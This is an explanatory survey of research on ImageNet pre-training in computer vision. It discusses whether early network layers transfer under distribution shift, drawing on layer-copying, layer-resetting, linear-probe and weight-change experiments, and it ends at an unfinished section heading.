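# ImageNet pre-training, early-layer features and adaptation under distribution shift

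## Pre-trained networks, layers and distribution shift

Pre-training means training a neural network on a large general dataset before training it on the task of interest. In image recognition, the general dataset has usually been ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Engineers at a hospital with a few hundred labelled scans, for example, usually download a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, replace its last layer, and train it on the scans, rather than starting from random weights.

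The practice is based on the belief that the layers nearest the input image (the early or lower layers) detect features found in any picture, such as edges, while the layers nearest the output (the upper layers) detect features specific to the original classes. If this is right, anyone adapting the network can leave the lower layers alone and change only the upper ones. The belief is harder to defend under distribution shift, which is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. For example, a new scanner changes how images look, while a new species in front of a wildlife camera changes what they show, and there is no obvious reason why both shifts should affect the same layers.

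### ImageNet

"ImageNet" can refer to two datasets. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the full database held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. The categories come from WordNet, a database of English words arranged from general to specific. The smaller dataset, ImageNet-1k, was used in a yearly competition from 2010 to 2017. Its 2012 version has 1,281,167 training images and 1,000 classes, and "ImageNet weights" normally means weights trained on it. In the 2012 competition, a deep network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton beat every other entry by a wide margin (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021).

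The competition's photographs come from Flickr and other search engines. Each has a single label, and no class contains another. A large share of the photographs show animals, and 118 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds.

The full ImageNet database is called ImageNet-21k or ImageNet-22k. Its labels overlap, so one picture of a cow may be labelled "cow" and another "animal", which interferes with training. In *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses*, Ridnik, Noy and colleagues (2021) attributed the greater popularity of ImageNet-1k to this overlap and to the full dataset's size of 1.3 terabytes. Their own networks did better on later tasks after training on a cleaned version of the full dataset than after training on ImageNet-1k.

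### How an image passes through the layers

A network receives an image as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel. The first layer of a convolutional network holds a set of filters, each a square of weights a few pixels wide. The network slides each filter across the image, multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. This produces a map with high values wherever the image resembles the filter. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's maps, so values in higher layers depend on larger regions of the image. The final layer, or head, turns the last set of features into one score per class.

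A network with $n$ layers computes $f(x) = f_n(\ldots f_2(f_1(x)))$, so changing one layer alters the inputs to all later layers but to none of the earlier ones. Researchers often treat several layers as one block. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) divides ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, into four blocks and a head.

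A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, so an image of 512 by 512 pixels gives 1,024 of them. An embedding layer turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. In each of the attention blocks that follow, every token takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the others. Many ViTs add one token that belongs to no patch and gathers a summary of the whole image for the head. A token can use information from the far corner of the image in the first attention block, while an early convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood, so "early layer" does not mean quite the same thing in ViTs and convolutional networks.

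The first convolutional layer learns much the same filters across different datasets and training objectives, including some objectives that use no labels. Some of these filters resemble Gabor filters, which are short striped patterns that fade towards their borders and respond to edges at one angle. Others are blobs of colour. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) remarked in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that these filters appear so reliably on natural images that researchers who see anything else suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug.

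### Starting weights, frozen layers and training order

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps from a starting point called the initialisation. Training from scratch starts from random weights. Training can also start from a copy of a pre-trained network's weights, usually with a new, random head because the new task has different classes.

The next choice is which layers to train. A frozen layer keeps its weights fixed during further training. Linear probing trains only a linear classifier on top of the frozen pre-trained layers. Full fine-tuning trains all layers, starting from their pre-trained weights.

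*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, demonstrates a linear probe using ResNet-18, a network of about 11.7 million weights trained on ImageNet. It removes the 1,000-class head and runs each new image through the remaining layers once to get 512 numbers. A new linear layer trained on those numbers for 30 images reaches 98.1% accuracy on test images. The same procedure with a toy network, pre-trained on a couple of thousand images of two categories, reaches 69.5%.

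Whether to freeze layers depends partly on the number of target images relative to the number of weights. With few images and many weights, full fine-tuning can overfit, meaning that the network learns chance patterns in its small training set. Yosinski and colleagues noted that with plenty of images, overfitting is less of a risk and fine-tuning can improve the features; with a very large dataset, there is little need to copy pre-trained weights.

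Lee and colleagues write $S$ for the set of layers that may change. Full fine-tuning is then $S = \{1, \ldots, n\}$, and training only the last layer is $S = \{n\}$. Selective fine-tuning, which they call surgical fine-tuning, is a middle course in which $S$ can be a single block anywhere in the network, including the first.

$S$ can also grow as training proceeds. In *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021) start at the input end and train the lowest block for several passes through the data before unfreezing the next. They reasoned that new early weights should be enough to handle a change in brightness or blur, and that training every layer at once needlessly destroys structure higher up. *Train your classifier first* (2021) describes a top-down scheme that trains the upper layers first, freezes them, and then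 retrains the layers below. Gradual unfreezing from the head downwards, a common precaution in transfer learning, follows the same order but doesn't refreeze the top.

### From ImageNet to source to target

*Deep Visual Domain Adaptation*, a survey by Wang and Deng (2018), uses "source domain" to mean the plentifully labelled data on which a model learns its task, and "target domain" to mean the different data, with few or no labels, that the model must then handle. Lighting, pose and image quality are typical causes of the difference.

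ImageNet pre-training often comes before training on the source and target domains, which makes three stages. On VisDA-C, a benchmark that moves from computer-rendered objects to photographs, the standard procedure is to train on ImageNet, then on the renderings, then on the photographs. Eastwood and colleagues found that existing adaptation methods fail there without the ImageNet stage. Other studies leave out a stage. For instance, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, test on the target domain without training on it.

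| Experiment | Pre-training | Source-domain training | Target-domain use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yosinski and colleagues | half of the ImageNet classes | none | training on the other half |
| Lee and colleagues, corrupted small images | none (random weights) | CIFAR-10 | training on a few corrupted images |
| Lee and colleagues, new subtypes of a class | ImageNet | the old subtypes | training on a few images of the new ones |
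| Lee and colleagues, tissue slides and satellite images | CLIP | the source hospitals or regions | training on a few images from the new ones |
| Cohen-Wang and colleagues, variants of ImageNet | various large datasets | ImageNet | testing only |

Lee and colleagues also use the term "pre-training" differently, to mean the source stage. Their runs on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, involved no other pre-training, so they are evidence about features learned from CIFAR-10 and apply to ImageNet features only by analogy. For tissue slides, they started from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web rather than ImageNet.

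### Kinds of shift

Lee and colleagues sort shifts by where the change sits between pixels and label:

- **Input-level shift** changes how images look. The target picture is the same frog, but grainy or blurred.
- **Feature-level shift** changes which subtypes of a class appear. The class is still "vegetables", but the source photographs showed, say, carrots and the target photographs show cabbages.
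- **Output-level shift** changes how features relate to labels. In an artificial case the images of CIFAR-10 stay as they are while the ten labels swap places in pairs, so that a picture of an aeroplane now has to come out as "truck".

The output-level group also includes shifts in which a spurious correlation in the source data no longer holds in the target data. If hair colour correlates with gender in the source face photographs, a model may use one to predict the other, and it will then fail on a target set where all combinations of the two are equally common.

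Much of the input-level group overlaps with what Eastwood and colleagues call measurement shift. In their model, an environment $E$ turns an underlying scene $L$, with its objects and their shapes and poses, into an image $X = m_E(L)$. A new camera, scanner or tissue stain changes the mapping $m_E$ but not the scene. The old features would still work if the network could extract them from the new images.

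Real shifts seldom fit one level exactly, so Lee and colleagues place them by what they judge to be the dominant change. They put tissue slides from a new hospital close to the input level, because the lighting differs, and satellite images of a new region close to the feature level, because buildings there differ in shape and spacing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead distinguish shifts that only reweight kinds of input already present in training (in-support) from shifts that bring new kinds (out-of-support).

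### Effective robustness

A model that is more accurate on ordinary images is usually more accurate on shifted ones too, so accuracy under shift reflects both general skill and resistance to the shift. Effective robustness separates the two by measuring how far a model's accuracy under shift exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts. Suppose researchers train many networks from scratch on photographs, test each on photographs and sketches, and plot one accuracy against the other. The points often lie close to a line. If a pre-trained model scores 75% on photographs, and the line predicts 60% on sketches but the model scores 66%, its effective robustness is 6 percentage points.

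The fit uses transformed accuracies. With $\Phi^{-1}$ for the probit function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, Cohen-Wang and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{ER}(M) = \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{shift}}(M) - \Phi\big(\hat a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{ref}}(M)) + \hat b\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is accuracy without the shift and $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ are the slope and intercept of the line through the models trained from scratch. The probit scale stretches the ends of the range: the step from 98% to 99% is about eleven times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. Some researchers use the logit, $\log(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$ for an accuracy $\alpha$, instead. The choice hardly matters. On ImageNet, *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that a line explains 98.4% of the variance in raw accuracies, 99.5% after the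 probit and 99.6% after the logit.

If the slope in the invented example is 1, the same line predicts about 73% on sketches for a model with 85% on photographs. A pre-trained model with those two scores beats the first model on sketches by 7 points, but its effective robustness is zero because a network trained from scratch to the same accuracy on photographs would have done as well on sketches.

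The measure's reliability depends on which models are used to fit the line and how close the points lie to it. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) includes in the baseline only models that were trained on no data beyond ImageNet-1k and were not designed for robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider only shifts where the points lie near a line.

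### ImageNet weights beside web-scale models

ImageNet is no longer the largest or strongest starting point. CLIP learned by matching web images to their captions. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) introduced Meta's DINOv3, which learned without labels or captions from about 1.7 billion images, with ImageNet-1k mixed in. The paper also compared two versions of ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network. The version trained on ImageNet-22k labels scored 89.6% on ImageNet with corrected labels, against 88.9% for the DINOv3 version. On ImageNet-R, which holds paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same classes, the label-trained version scored 58.4% and the DINOv3 version 81.3%. The two differed in more than their training data, because the DINOv3 version had learned to imitate a far larger network. Captions do not seem to be the source of robustness. When *Data or Language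 Supervision* (2025) matched the training data of a CLIP model and a DINO model, the two were about equally robust.

The ranking is less settled for images other than ordinary photographs. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues, 2026) found that, after full fine-tuning, DINOv3 weights did better than ImageNet weights on colour images from factory inspection but worse on X-rays of metal castings (27.84 against 29.74 on a detection score). With frozen layers, DINOv3 was much further behind on the X-rays (7.88 against 21.32). Each setting was run only once, and the castings set has only 706 training images. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025) used 816,183 chest radiographs in seven datasets. At 512 by 512 pixels, DINOv3 was ahead on every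 dataset except the children's. ImageNet weights are therefore not better for X-rays in general. The two studies differ in the amount of data, the task and the resolution, and either result could depend on any of these.

ImageNet weights are still in everyday use. *Introduction to Computer Vision* calls them the default starting point, and *IFC-SSL-Bench* (2026) finds that starting from them gives a substantial advantage in further label-free training on images of cells.

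### Generic below, specific above

Yosinski and colleagues give the reasoning behind the standard belief that early layers are general and later ones specific. First-layer filters look alike whatever the dataset, while the last layer scores particular classes, so the network must change from general to specific somewhere in between. They asked whether one can measure how general a layer is, whether the change happens at one layer or over several, and where it happens. Their layer-copying experiments support the view that early layers are general, at least among ImageNet photographs. By 2018, Wang and Deng treated it as common knowledge that features become sharply less transferable in the higher layers. The practice of retraining only the top of a network is based on this view, and Eastwood and colleagues explain that it assumes new high-level concepts are new combinations of old low-level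 features.

Similar filters emerge from many sets of natural photographs, which suggests that early layers depend little on what the photographs show. This is much weaker evidence that they depend little on how the photographs look. A filter tuned to crisp edges may respond weakly to blurred ones, or respond all over a noisy image, and the layers above then receive input unlike anything in their training. *Rethinking Two Consensuses of the Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) reports signs that the first layer is more sensitive than the next ones to a move away from ImageNet. A layer could therefore be general across classes and still be the first to need retraining when the scanner changes.

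## Experiments that copy layers from one network to another

Yosinski and colleagues defined features learned on task A as general to the extent that they also work for another task B, so a layer can be general with respect to one task but specific with respect to another. To measure this, they copied layers from a network trained on A into a new network, trained the remaining layers on B, and compared the result with a network trained on B from scratch.

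### Two halves of ImageNet

Yosinski et al. (2014) randomly divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes into two groups of 500, A and B, each with about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each group. Then, for every $n$ from 1 to 7, they copied the first $n$ layers of each network into a new network, gave the remaining layers random weights, and trained the new network on B.

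| Name | Source of the first $n$ layers | Copied layers during training on B |
|---|---|---|
| A$n$B | network trained on A | frozen |
| A$n$B+ | network trained on A | fine-tuned |
| B$n$B | network trained on B | frozen |
| B$n$B+ | network trained on B | fine-tuned |

Copying layers back onto the same task serves as a control. A3B differs from a network trained normally on B in two ways: its three lower layers learned from other classes, and they were frozen, so they could not adjust to the upper layers during training. Either difference could lower its accuracy. B3B's lower layers learned from the same classes, so any drop in its accuracy comes from the freezing. Any further drop in A3B comes from the change of classes.

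The network trained normally on B classified 62.5% of test images correctly, and B1B and B2B matched it. Accuracy fell when more layers were copied, most of all with four or five, but was nearly back to normal with six or seven. The copied features had been learned from the same classes, so they suited the task. Yosinski and colleagues attributed the loss to fragile co-adaptation, in which neurons in neighbouring layers come to depend on one another during joint training in ways that the upper layers cannot relearn alone. With six or seven layers copied, there is little left to relearn, so accuracy recovers. The loss also disappeared when the copied layers were allowed to train too (B$n$B+).

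Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly between the two halves. Layer 3 showed a slight loss, and layers 4 to 7 showed a larger one. The control shows that most of the loss at layers 3 to 5 came from broken co-adaptation, and most of the loss at layers 6 and 7 came from specialisation. Without the control, the results would have suggested that features start to become specific to their classes around layer 3 or 4.

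With the copied layers fine-tuned, the A$n$B+ networks beat the network trained only on B by 1.6% on average, and by 2.1% with five or more copied layers. Transfer usually helps because the target dataset is small, but B had 645,000 images. Longer training doesn't explain the gain either, because the B$n$B+ networks trained just as long and scored 1.4% lower than the A$n$B+ networks. Some effect of training on A apparently lasted through 450,000 further training steps. Each network took nine and a half days to train, so there are few runs per layer, and the gain is an average over several layers.

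### Distant classes and random filters

Splitting ImageNet's classes at random leaves similar classes in both halves. For instance, each half gets six or seven of the 13 kinds of cat. Yosinski and colleagues therefore made a second split, between 551 classes of man-made things and 449 classes of natural ones. Copying and freezing layers 1 to 7 lowered accuracy by 25% with this split, compared with 8% with the random split.

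Yosinski and colleagues also tried frozen random filters in place of copied ones. Accuracy fell quickly over the first two layers and was close to chance from the third, so even features learned from the most distant classes beat random ones. Jarrett and colleagues had reported in 2009 that random filters worked almost as well as learned ones, but they used networks of two or three layers and a much smaller dataset. The near-chance scores may exaggerate how bad random filters are, because the network with three random layers failed to converge, and Yosinski and colleagues say that other settings might have fixed this.

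### The same test on newer architectures

The 25% loss depends heavily on the network. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2025), Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues repeated the transfer from man-made to natural classes. A ResNet-50 kept 92.5% of its accuracy with all 49 convolutional layers copied and frozen. The smaller ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept far less, not much more than the 2014 network.

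Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, may be part of the explanation. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) showed that deleting a single block barely harms a trained residual network, while deleting a layer from VGG, a plain stack of convolutional layers, makes it fail. This suggests weaker co-adaptation in residual networks. But the small ResNets have skip connections too, so these cannot be the whole explanation. Babaiee and colleagues argue that if specialised upper layers were inherent in convolutional networks, deeper and more accurate networks should show more specialisation, but they found less. However, their ResNet comparison lacks the same-task control, so broken co-adaptation might account for much of what the small networks lost.

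They also froze the upper layers of a ResNet-18 and retrained the lower ones. Under the usual interpretation, the result would imply that the upper layers are general and the lower ones specific. Freezing experiments of either kind partly measure how well the trainable layers can make up for the frozen ones.

ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, lost no accuracy at any depth, but the test was easier. ConvNeXt splits convolution into two steps. A depthwise filter detects a spatial pattern in a single feature map, and a pointwise step then mixes the maps at each position. Babaiee and colleagues froze only the depthwise filters and trained all the pointwise weights on the new classes. Accuracy was 86.9% with or without copied filters, and 86.2% after they shuffled the filters at random across layers. So the spatial patterns are general at every depth, but this doesn't show that whole layers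 are, because the pointwise weights determine how the patterns combine.

When they froze the pointwise weights instead, accuracy fell even on the dataset the weights came from, dropping from 87.6% to 63.6% on food photographs. They suspect the cause is the same fragile co-adaptation that Yosinski and colleagues found eleven years earlier.

Later work narrowed the set of spatial patterns further. In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, networks with eight distinct frozen filters exceeded 80% accuracy on ImageNet. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) replaced the learned filters with eight mathematical ones, built from Gaussian smoothing and differences between neighbouring pixels, and a reduced ConvNeXt lost little accuracy with them. Because a short formula can describe these filters, they presumably hold little information about specific object classes.

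For vision transformers, the closest counterpart is *IRIS* (2026), which freezes the lower blocks and trains small add-on weights in the blocks above. The best place to start adding these weights was about a quarter of the way up in DINOv3 and a tenth of the way up in AIMv2. This difference is a reason to avoid any fixed rule about how many layers to freeze. Neither model had ordinary ImageNet pre-training.

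Another variant, model stitching, tries to avoid co-adaptation by placing a small trainable layer between the lower part of one network and the upper part of another. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) joined an ImageNet network to one trained on the celebrity-face dataset CelebA and lost only 3% in relative accuracy, even at the highest layers. But Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, got high accuracy from joins between layers at quite different depths. They suspect that the connecting layer finds some other representation that happens to work. If so, a successful join is weak evidence that two networks share features.

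### A change of classes, not of looks

Both halves of the 2014 experiment consist of ImageNet photographs, with the same mixture of cameras, lighting and image quality. The almost perfect transfer of layers 1 and 2 is therefore evidence that these layers transfer to photographs of different subjects, but not that they transfer when the cameras, lighting or image quality change. The split between man-made and natural classes has the same limit.

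Venkatesan, Gattupalli and Li (2016) made much the same criticism in *Neural Dataset Generality* and ran freezing tests between different datasets, including handwritten digits, street numbers and small photographs. They scored a source dataset by dividing the accuracy on the target dataset with the source's layers frozen by the accuracy when training from scratch. They expected the score to change if source and target were swapped. For example, they expected filters learned from rotated digits to work better on upright digits than the reverse, because rotated digits contain more kinds of edge.

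Babaiee and colleagues found a similar asymmetry, which depended mainly on dataset size. Depthwise filters learned from ImageNet photographs worked slightly better on hand-drawn sketches than filters learned from the sketches themselves. On pet photographs, filters learned from 50,000 sketches gave accuracy 11.5 percentage points higher than filters learned from the roughly 4,000 pet photographs. Spatial filters can therefore still work after a large change in the images' appearance, provided that the network can use labelled target images to relearn how to combine them.

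### Shuffled images

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, deliberately varied how the target images looked. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on four targets: photographs, clip art and quick line drawings of everyday objects, and chest X-rays. They also trained the same architecture from scratch on each target. Each target had 50,000 training images. Pre-training helped most on photographs. On clip art it raised accuracy from 57.9% to 74.3%. It also helped on line drawings and X-rays, where one would expect ImageNet features to be less useful.

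To find out why, they cut each target image into square blocks and shuffled the blocks. Large blocks keep some recognisable parts, but one-pixel blocks destroy every shape and edge and leave only the collection of pixel values. In the most extreme version, they also shuffled the red, green and blue values independently. Pre-trained networks and networks trained from scratch both got worse as the blocks shrank. The relative advantage of pre-training also shrank on photographs and clip art, as expected if it comes from reusing visual features, but it did not shrink on line drawings. On shuffled images, the pre-trained networks still learned at about their usual speed, while networks trained from scratch learned much more slowly than usual.

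Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that pre-trained weights carry over low-level statistics of the data as well as features. Their experiment shows a benefit that cannot come from edge detectors, since the images had no edges. It is less certain that the benefit comes from pixel statistics, because pre-trained weights may simply have a scale that makes training easier, a possibility raised in earlier work on medical images. In either case, a gain from ImageNet weights on an unusual kind of image does not prove that the network is reusing ImageNet features.

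### One basin

Every possible setting of a network's weights has a loss, so one can picture training as a walk downhill across a landscape. A basin is a low region of it. To test whether two trained networks with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ lie in the same basin, one measures the loss along the straight line between them,

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_1 + \lambda\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

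If the loss rises sharply along the path between two networks' weights, a barrier separates them. Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights, and some of the mixtures performed slightly better than either original network. Networks trained from scratch had clear barriers between them, even when they started from identical random weights. On clip art, the distance between two fine-tuned networks was 178, compared with 822 between two networks trained from scratch. The difference was much smaller on chest X-rays, where the distances were 200 and 255.

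Even networks fine-tuned on different targets, such as photographs and line drawings, seemed to stay in the same basin. This may help explain the lingering gain in the 2014 experiment, because fine-tuning doesn't change a network enough to erase the influence of its starting weights.

Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, confirmed that ResNet-50s fine-tuned from the same ImageNet-trained network share a basin. This held on three sets of ordinary photographs, both with and without labels in pre-training. When higher learning rates and longer training pushed networks out of the basin, they lost the benefit of transfer. But networks from the same basin make similar mistakes, so combining them helps less. On a scene-recognition task, five networks voting together reached 62.2% accuracy when they came from one pre-trained network and 64.7%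 when they came from five.

### Resetting single layers

Resetting a layer to its initial weights tests whether training needed to change it. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset one layer of a trained network at a time, left the others alone, and measured accuracy without retraining. They called a layer critical if accuracy collapsed and ambient if it barely changed. In VGG networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the lower layers were critical and the upper ones ambient. ResNets had critical layers throughout. In fully connected networks, a layer's sensitivity to resetting had no obvious relation to how far its weights had moved during training.

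In a network trained from scratch, resetting a layer restores its random initial weights, so the first layer is critical, as expected. In a fine-tuned network, the reset restores the ImageNet weights, so a critical layer is one where those weights were not good enough for the new task.

Neyshabur and colleagues reset the layers of their networks for chest X-rays and saw much the same pattern as Zhang and colleagues, except that the head of the fine-tuned network, which had started from random weights, was now critical. The first convolutional layer was critical as well. They then applied a finer measure. For layer $i$, with initial weights $\theta_i^0$ and final weights $\theta_i^F$, it is

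$$\mu_i = \min_{0 \le \alpha,\sigma \le 1} \left\{ \frac{\alpha^2\, \lVert \theta_i^F - \theta_i^0 \rVert^2}{\sigma^2} \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)}\, L\big((1-\alpha)\theta_i^0 + \alpha\theta_i^F + u\big) \le \epsilon \right\},$$

where $L$ is the training loss with all other layers at their final weights. The value is small if the layer can go most of the way back to its start, and tolerate a lot of random noise $u$ there, before the loss exceeds $\epsilon$. Using a modified version of this measure, they found that layers became more critical towards the output, which they read as agreement with Yosinski and colleagues.

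The two results seem to conflict about the first layer. Specialisation may increase with depth, while the first layer separately has to adjust to images that don't look like photographs. It may adjust even when the target images are photographs, since *Rethinking Two Consensuses of the Transferability in Deep Learning* shows first-layer features changing during fine-tuning on pictures of birds.

Resetting one layer at a time can also make a network look more robust than it is. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the ambient layers of a ResNet-152 together, it performed poorly. The boundary between old and new weights also matters here, as it did in the copying experiments. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) found that the critical layers of vision transformers were often located where copied layers met newly initialised ones.

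### One image instead of a million

If early layers depend so little on the classes, they may not need a million photographs either. In *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) generated 1,281,167 training images from a single picture by cropping, rescaling and rotating it and changing its colours. They trained AlexNet, an eight-layer network like the one in the 2014 experiment, with three methods that need no labels. One of these, DeepCluster, repeatedly groups images by their features and trains the network to predict the group. They then trained a linear probe for ImageNet on each convolutional layer. The table gives each probe's accuracy in per cent.

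| Training of the frozen network | Original images | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels | 1,281,167 | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| DeepCluster on ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 18.0 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 30.6 |
| DeepCluster on one photograph | 1 | 20.7 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| none (random weights) | 0 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |

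Training on one photograph was enough for the first layer. At the second layer, it came within a point of training on a million unlabelled photographs but was almost five points behind training with labels, and from layer 3 upwards the gap was wide. The paper's summary, that one image can teach the first few layers as well as millions of labelled images, is therefore too strong for ImageNet beyond layer 1.

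Asano and colleagues also froze the first two layers and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet with labels. The network reached 52.5% accuracy with layers learned from one photograph, 42.6% with random layers, and 59.4% with ordinary training throughout. Broken co-adaptation is an unlikely cause of the seven-point shortfall, since Yosinski and colleagues found none at layers 1 and 2 in a very similar network. The second layer probably learns something from a varied set of photographs that it can't learn from just one. The shortfall disappeared when the two layers were allowed to continue training.

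The choice of picture mattered little, and with DeepCluster a drawing did nearly as well as a photograph. The alterations had a large effect. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, the network learned almost nothing from unaltered copies of one picture, and random rescaling alone added about ten points or more at every layer. So the early layers learned largely from the alterations the researchers chose, which imitate ordinary variation in size, angle and lighting. A target that varies in other ways, such as in sensor noise, could need different early filters, and tests on ImageNet and CIFAR photographs would not reveal this.

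*Scaling Backwards* (2024) pre-trained vision transformers without photographs, using slightly altered copies of a single fractal. After full fine-tuning, these models matched ones pre-trained on ImageNet-1k. Pre-training on the fractal gave a good starting point, but full fine-tuning lets every layer change, so the early layers might not do as well if they stayed frozen.

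## Measuring single layers by weight change and by linear probes

Copying and resetting experiments test a layer by replacing its weights. Two methods that take less compute are comparing the layer's weights before and after fine-tuning to see how far they moved, and training a linear probe on the layer's output to see how accurate the probe is. Under distribution shift, the two methods seem to locate the problem at opposite ends of the network. Fine-tuning moves the first layer's weights a lot, which suggests that early layers fit the new images badly, but probes lose accuracy at the last layers.

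### Distance moved during fine-tuning

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Two Consensuses of Transferability in Deep Learning*, reasoned that good starting weights leave fine-tuning little distance to cover. Let $r$ be a layer's random weights, $a$ its weights after pre-training, and $b$ its weights after training on the target task. The layer's transferability is then

$$T = \frac{d(r, b)}{d(a, b)}, \qquad d(u, v) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} |u_i - v_i|,$$

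where $K$ is the number of weights. Suppose a layer's fine-tuned weights lie 0.030 from random weights on average, and 0.002 from the ImageNet weights. Its transferability is 15. If fine-tuning had moved the layer by 0.010 instead, the transferability would be 3. A value of 1 means that the pre-trained weights were no closer to the solution than random ones.

The ratio makes layers comparable. Early layers usually have fewer channels, so standard random initialisation gives them larger weights, which tend to change more in absolute terms. For the same reason, a whole network's score is the average of its layers' scores.

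Fine-tuning and training from scratch end at different weights, and $b$ could be either set. Chen and colleagues mainly used the fine-tuned weights, because the from-scratch weights gave erratic results. Fine-tuned weights stay fairly close to the ImageNet weights, so the numerator barely depends on the target dataset, and a low score mostly means that fine-tuning changed the layer's weights a lot.

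They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on twelve datasets, including photographs, paintings, clip art, satellite images and lung ultrasound. Nearly all the curves of transferability against depth were inverted U's. If early layers were the most general, transferability would have been highest in the first layer and fallen with depth, but the first layer scored very low on every dataset, even those made up of ordinary photographs. From the third block upwards, nine of the twelve curves fell with depth. The exceptions were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, and the ultrasound images. All three differ from ImageNet photographs in their fine detail.

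Chen and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar basic patterns in the new images produce large gradients in the first layer, which then changes drastically. On photographs of birds and flowers, the gradients were large at both ends of the network and small in the middle. Large gradients near the head are expected because the head starts from random weights. Chen and colleagues took the large gradients at the input end as a sign that the pre-trained weights don't fit the new images.

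Gradients in the first layer may also be large because a convolutional filter's gradient is a sum over all the positions where the network applies the filter. A ResNet-50 applies each filter at 12,544 positions in the first layer and at 49 in the last block. Gradients on fresh ImageNet photographs would be a useful baseline. If they had the same U shape, the shape would have little to do with distribution shift.

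### Whether the movement matters

Even if the new images cause the first layer's weights to change, freezing that layer might not reduce accuracy. In the layer-copying experiments, freezing the first two layers barely reduced accuracy when only the classes changed. Training can also change a layer's weights without improving accuracy much.

Ro and Choi (2020), in *AutoLR*, tested this more directly. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to find pictures of the same bird species, using 100 species for training and another 100 for testing. With a single learning rate for all layers, the lowest blocks moved most and the highest moved least. They then removed the top two of the 16 blocks, which improved retrieval, and cut the learning rate of the three lowest blocks to a tenth. The share of searches with the right species among the top results barely changed:

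| Version of the network | Right species in first place (%) |
|---|---|
| all 16 blocks, one learning rate | 63.49 |
| top two blocks removed | 67.00 |
| and lowest three blocks slowed to a tenth | 67.15 |
| top two blocks removed, rates set so that movement grows with depth | 68.33 |

So most of the weight change in the early layers was unnecessary, and the network performed slightly better when the lower blocks changed least. However, the images were ordinary photographs of birds, and changing the early layers might be more useful when the shift comes from a different scanner or added noise.

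The measure also exaggerates the pattern that Ro and Choi set out to correct. They divided the Euclidean length of a layer's change by the number of weights in the layer. If every weight moves by the same amount, a layer with 100 times as many weights gets a tenth of the score. The upper blocks of a ResNet-50 have many more weights than the lower ones, so they would score lower even if their weights moved just as much.

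Other measures give different results. *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks* (2019) also reports that the first few layers change most in absolute terms during fine-tuning, although across the whole networks, the weights before and after were more than 99.9% correlated. *Investigating Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Layer-Wise Weight Change* (2020) tracked convolutional networks during training on CIFAR and two datasets of small greyscale images, and found less relative change in early layers than in later ones. These results are compatible because the first concerns absolute distance after fine-tuning, and the second relative distance during ordinary training.

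Weights can also change without much effect on what a layer computes. *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (2023) compared layers' outputs instead of their weights, using a similarity measure based on canonical correlation analysis, which finds matching patterns in two sets of activations. When the networks were trained to classify knee scans, their first-layer features hardly changed. ImageNet pre-training had produced clean, Gabor-like filters, while pre-training on radiology images had produced fuzzier ones. Both kinds of network usually did about equally well on the target task, so the exact shape of the first filters may not matter much.

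A layer can matter even if its weights change little during training. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 from random weights. The upper layers changed much less than the lower ones, but accuracy fell badly when the researchers reset the upper layers to their starting weights.

### Dataset size and the number of updates

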